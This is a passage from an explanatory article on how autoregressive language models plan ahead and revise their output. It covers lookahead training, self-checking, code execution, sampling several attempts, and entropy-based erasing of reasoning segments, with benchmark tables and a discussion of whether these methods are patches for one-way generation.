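| ProsQA (finding which node a path reaches) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Extra depth doesn't explain the gains. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80.0 percent of the small Sudokus, barely more than the two-layer one.

The method did much less for models that had already trained on ordinary text. Noci and colleagues added it to OLMo 2, with one billion parameters, in two settings. The GSM8K score went from 38.0 percent to 39.0 or 37.9, depending on the setting, and the score on a test of algebra word problems went from 24.0 to 23.0 or 26.8. With Qwen 2.5, at half a billion parameters, Sudoku didn't improve. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead, which would fit the evidence on rhymes and articles. It is equally possible that a short period of further training is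 too little to teach the new skill, which would also produce small gains.

### Correcting the text afterwards

Once a model has finished a draft, the whole draft is to the left of whatever it writes next. When the model checks the shop function, it can attend to both `totals = []` on line 1 and `return totals[customer]` on line 40, which it couldn't do when it wrote line 1. It can then rewrite the function or, if a program can edit the file, write an instruction to replace one line. The model also writes this instruction from left to right, but the instruction can change the beginning of the function.

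A model that rereads its answer can use only what it could already work out, so it tends to miss its own mistakes. The version of self-criticism in Song's comparison had no clear advantage, and telling models to check their running totals helped little in Sinha and colleagues' dictionary experiment.

Running the code adds information from outside the model. With the brackets in place, Python stops at line 40 with an error saying that a list can't take a name as an index, which points to the fault. The Rust translation of Bun relied on this loop of writing, testing and editing. The loop only finds faults that the compiler or a test exposes.

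A checker can also choose among complete attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 94 percent for p = 0.3 and k = 8. Ma and colleagues used this approach on formal proofs, which a program can check with certainty. Many parallel attempts without thinking took a seventh of the time and a quarter of the tokens of ordinary thinking. The formula is optimistic for hard problems because attempts by one model tend to share the same mistakes.

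### Erasing a segment

Tests usually need a finished piece of work. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, remove doubtful passages while the model is still reasoning, and need no outside checker to do so. The program divides a chain of thought into segments, by default eight of up to 1,024 tokens, and measures how uncertain the model was in each. The main ingredient is entropy, computed at every position from the probabilities p of all the possible next tokens:

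H = −Σ p log p

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a choice of 99 to 1 gives 0.06. If a segment's score is too high compared with other attempts at the same problem, the program deletes the segment and the model rewrites it from the same starting point. The threshold rises with every retry, and after five retries the program keeps whatever the model has written, so a hard problem can't cause an endless loop. Deleting a segment also removes it from the model's input, so it can't encourage similar mistakes the way errors in the history did for Sinha and colleagues' models.

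Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 51,000 mathematics problems and compared the method with four other forms of reinforcement learning, including GRPO. The table shows average accuracy over 32 answers per problem. The baseline on each test is the best of the four other methods.

| Test | 4B, best baseline | 4B, with erasing | 8B, best baseline | 8B, with erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.5 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 57.5 |
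| AIME 2025 | 38.2 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 44.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 44.5 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.8 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and AIME has only 30 problems a year. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries didn't improve consistently. The larger model solved 76.7 percent of the AIME 2024 problems at least once, against 83.3 percent for the best baseline, and 80.0 percent of the AIME 2025 problems, against 66.7 percent. The comparison also holds the number of finished answers constant, not the number of tokens, so it doesn't account for the tokens used to write erased segments. With one retry instead of five, the score on AIME 2024 was 54.3, only half a point above the baseline.

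Uncertainty is an imperfect sign of error. If the model gives braces a probability of 0.9 and brackets 0.1, the entropy at that position is 0.33 whichever one the program samples, so entropy doesn't distinguish the right choice from the wrong one. It can reveal a mistake only if the model becomes uncertain about the text that follows, and only within the same segment or so, because the program doesn't return to segments it has accepted. Segments of 512 tokens worked best. Splitting the text into just two segments of 4,096 gave the worst result on most tests, as it leaves a long stretch for an error to spread before any check.

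### Patches, or how writing works

Critics can reply that planning and revising in this way only work around the defect. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of outside scoring models and of discarding whole answers, which they regard as compute-heavy patches for one-way generation. Noci and colleagues object that next-token training makes a model commit at every step and use the same computation on easy and hard tokens. A chain of thought changes neither of these things, since it consists of more steps of the same kind. The critics are also right about the extra computation. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B used nearly five times as many tokens with thinking as without it, and did no better.

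The usual answer is that people also draft and revise. Wu and colleagues cite a 1981 theory by Flower and Hayes, which divides writing into planning, turning ideas into text, and reviewing. The order of the words on a page doesn't show that the writer had no plan. But Lovelace and colleagues use the same observation about human writers to argue against plain left-to-right models, so the comparison doesn't settle whether such models can plan and revise. People can also think without words and cross things out, whereas a model that does all its planning in text uses compute for each token, and its mistakes stay in its context unless a program removes them.

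The two sides disagree partly because they are judging different things. The critics are judging a single run of the model, which can't take back a token, while their opponents are judging the system around it, which can edit any line. Despite the paper's title, it is the system that erases segments, because the model still writes each one from left to right and a rule outside the network does the deleting. STAR-LDM and latent lookahead come closer to changing the writing step itself, but so far they have shown clear gains only in models with fewer than a billion parameters.
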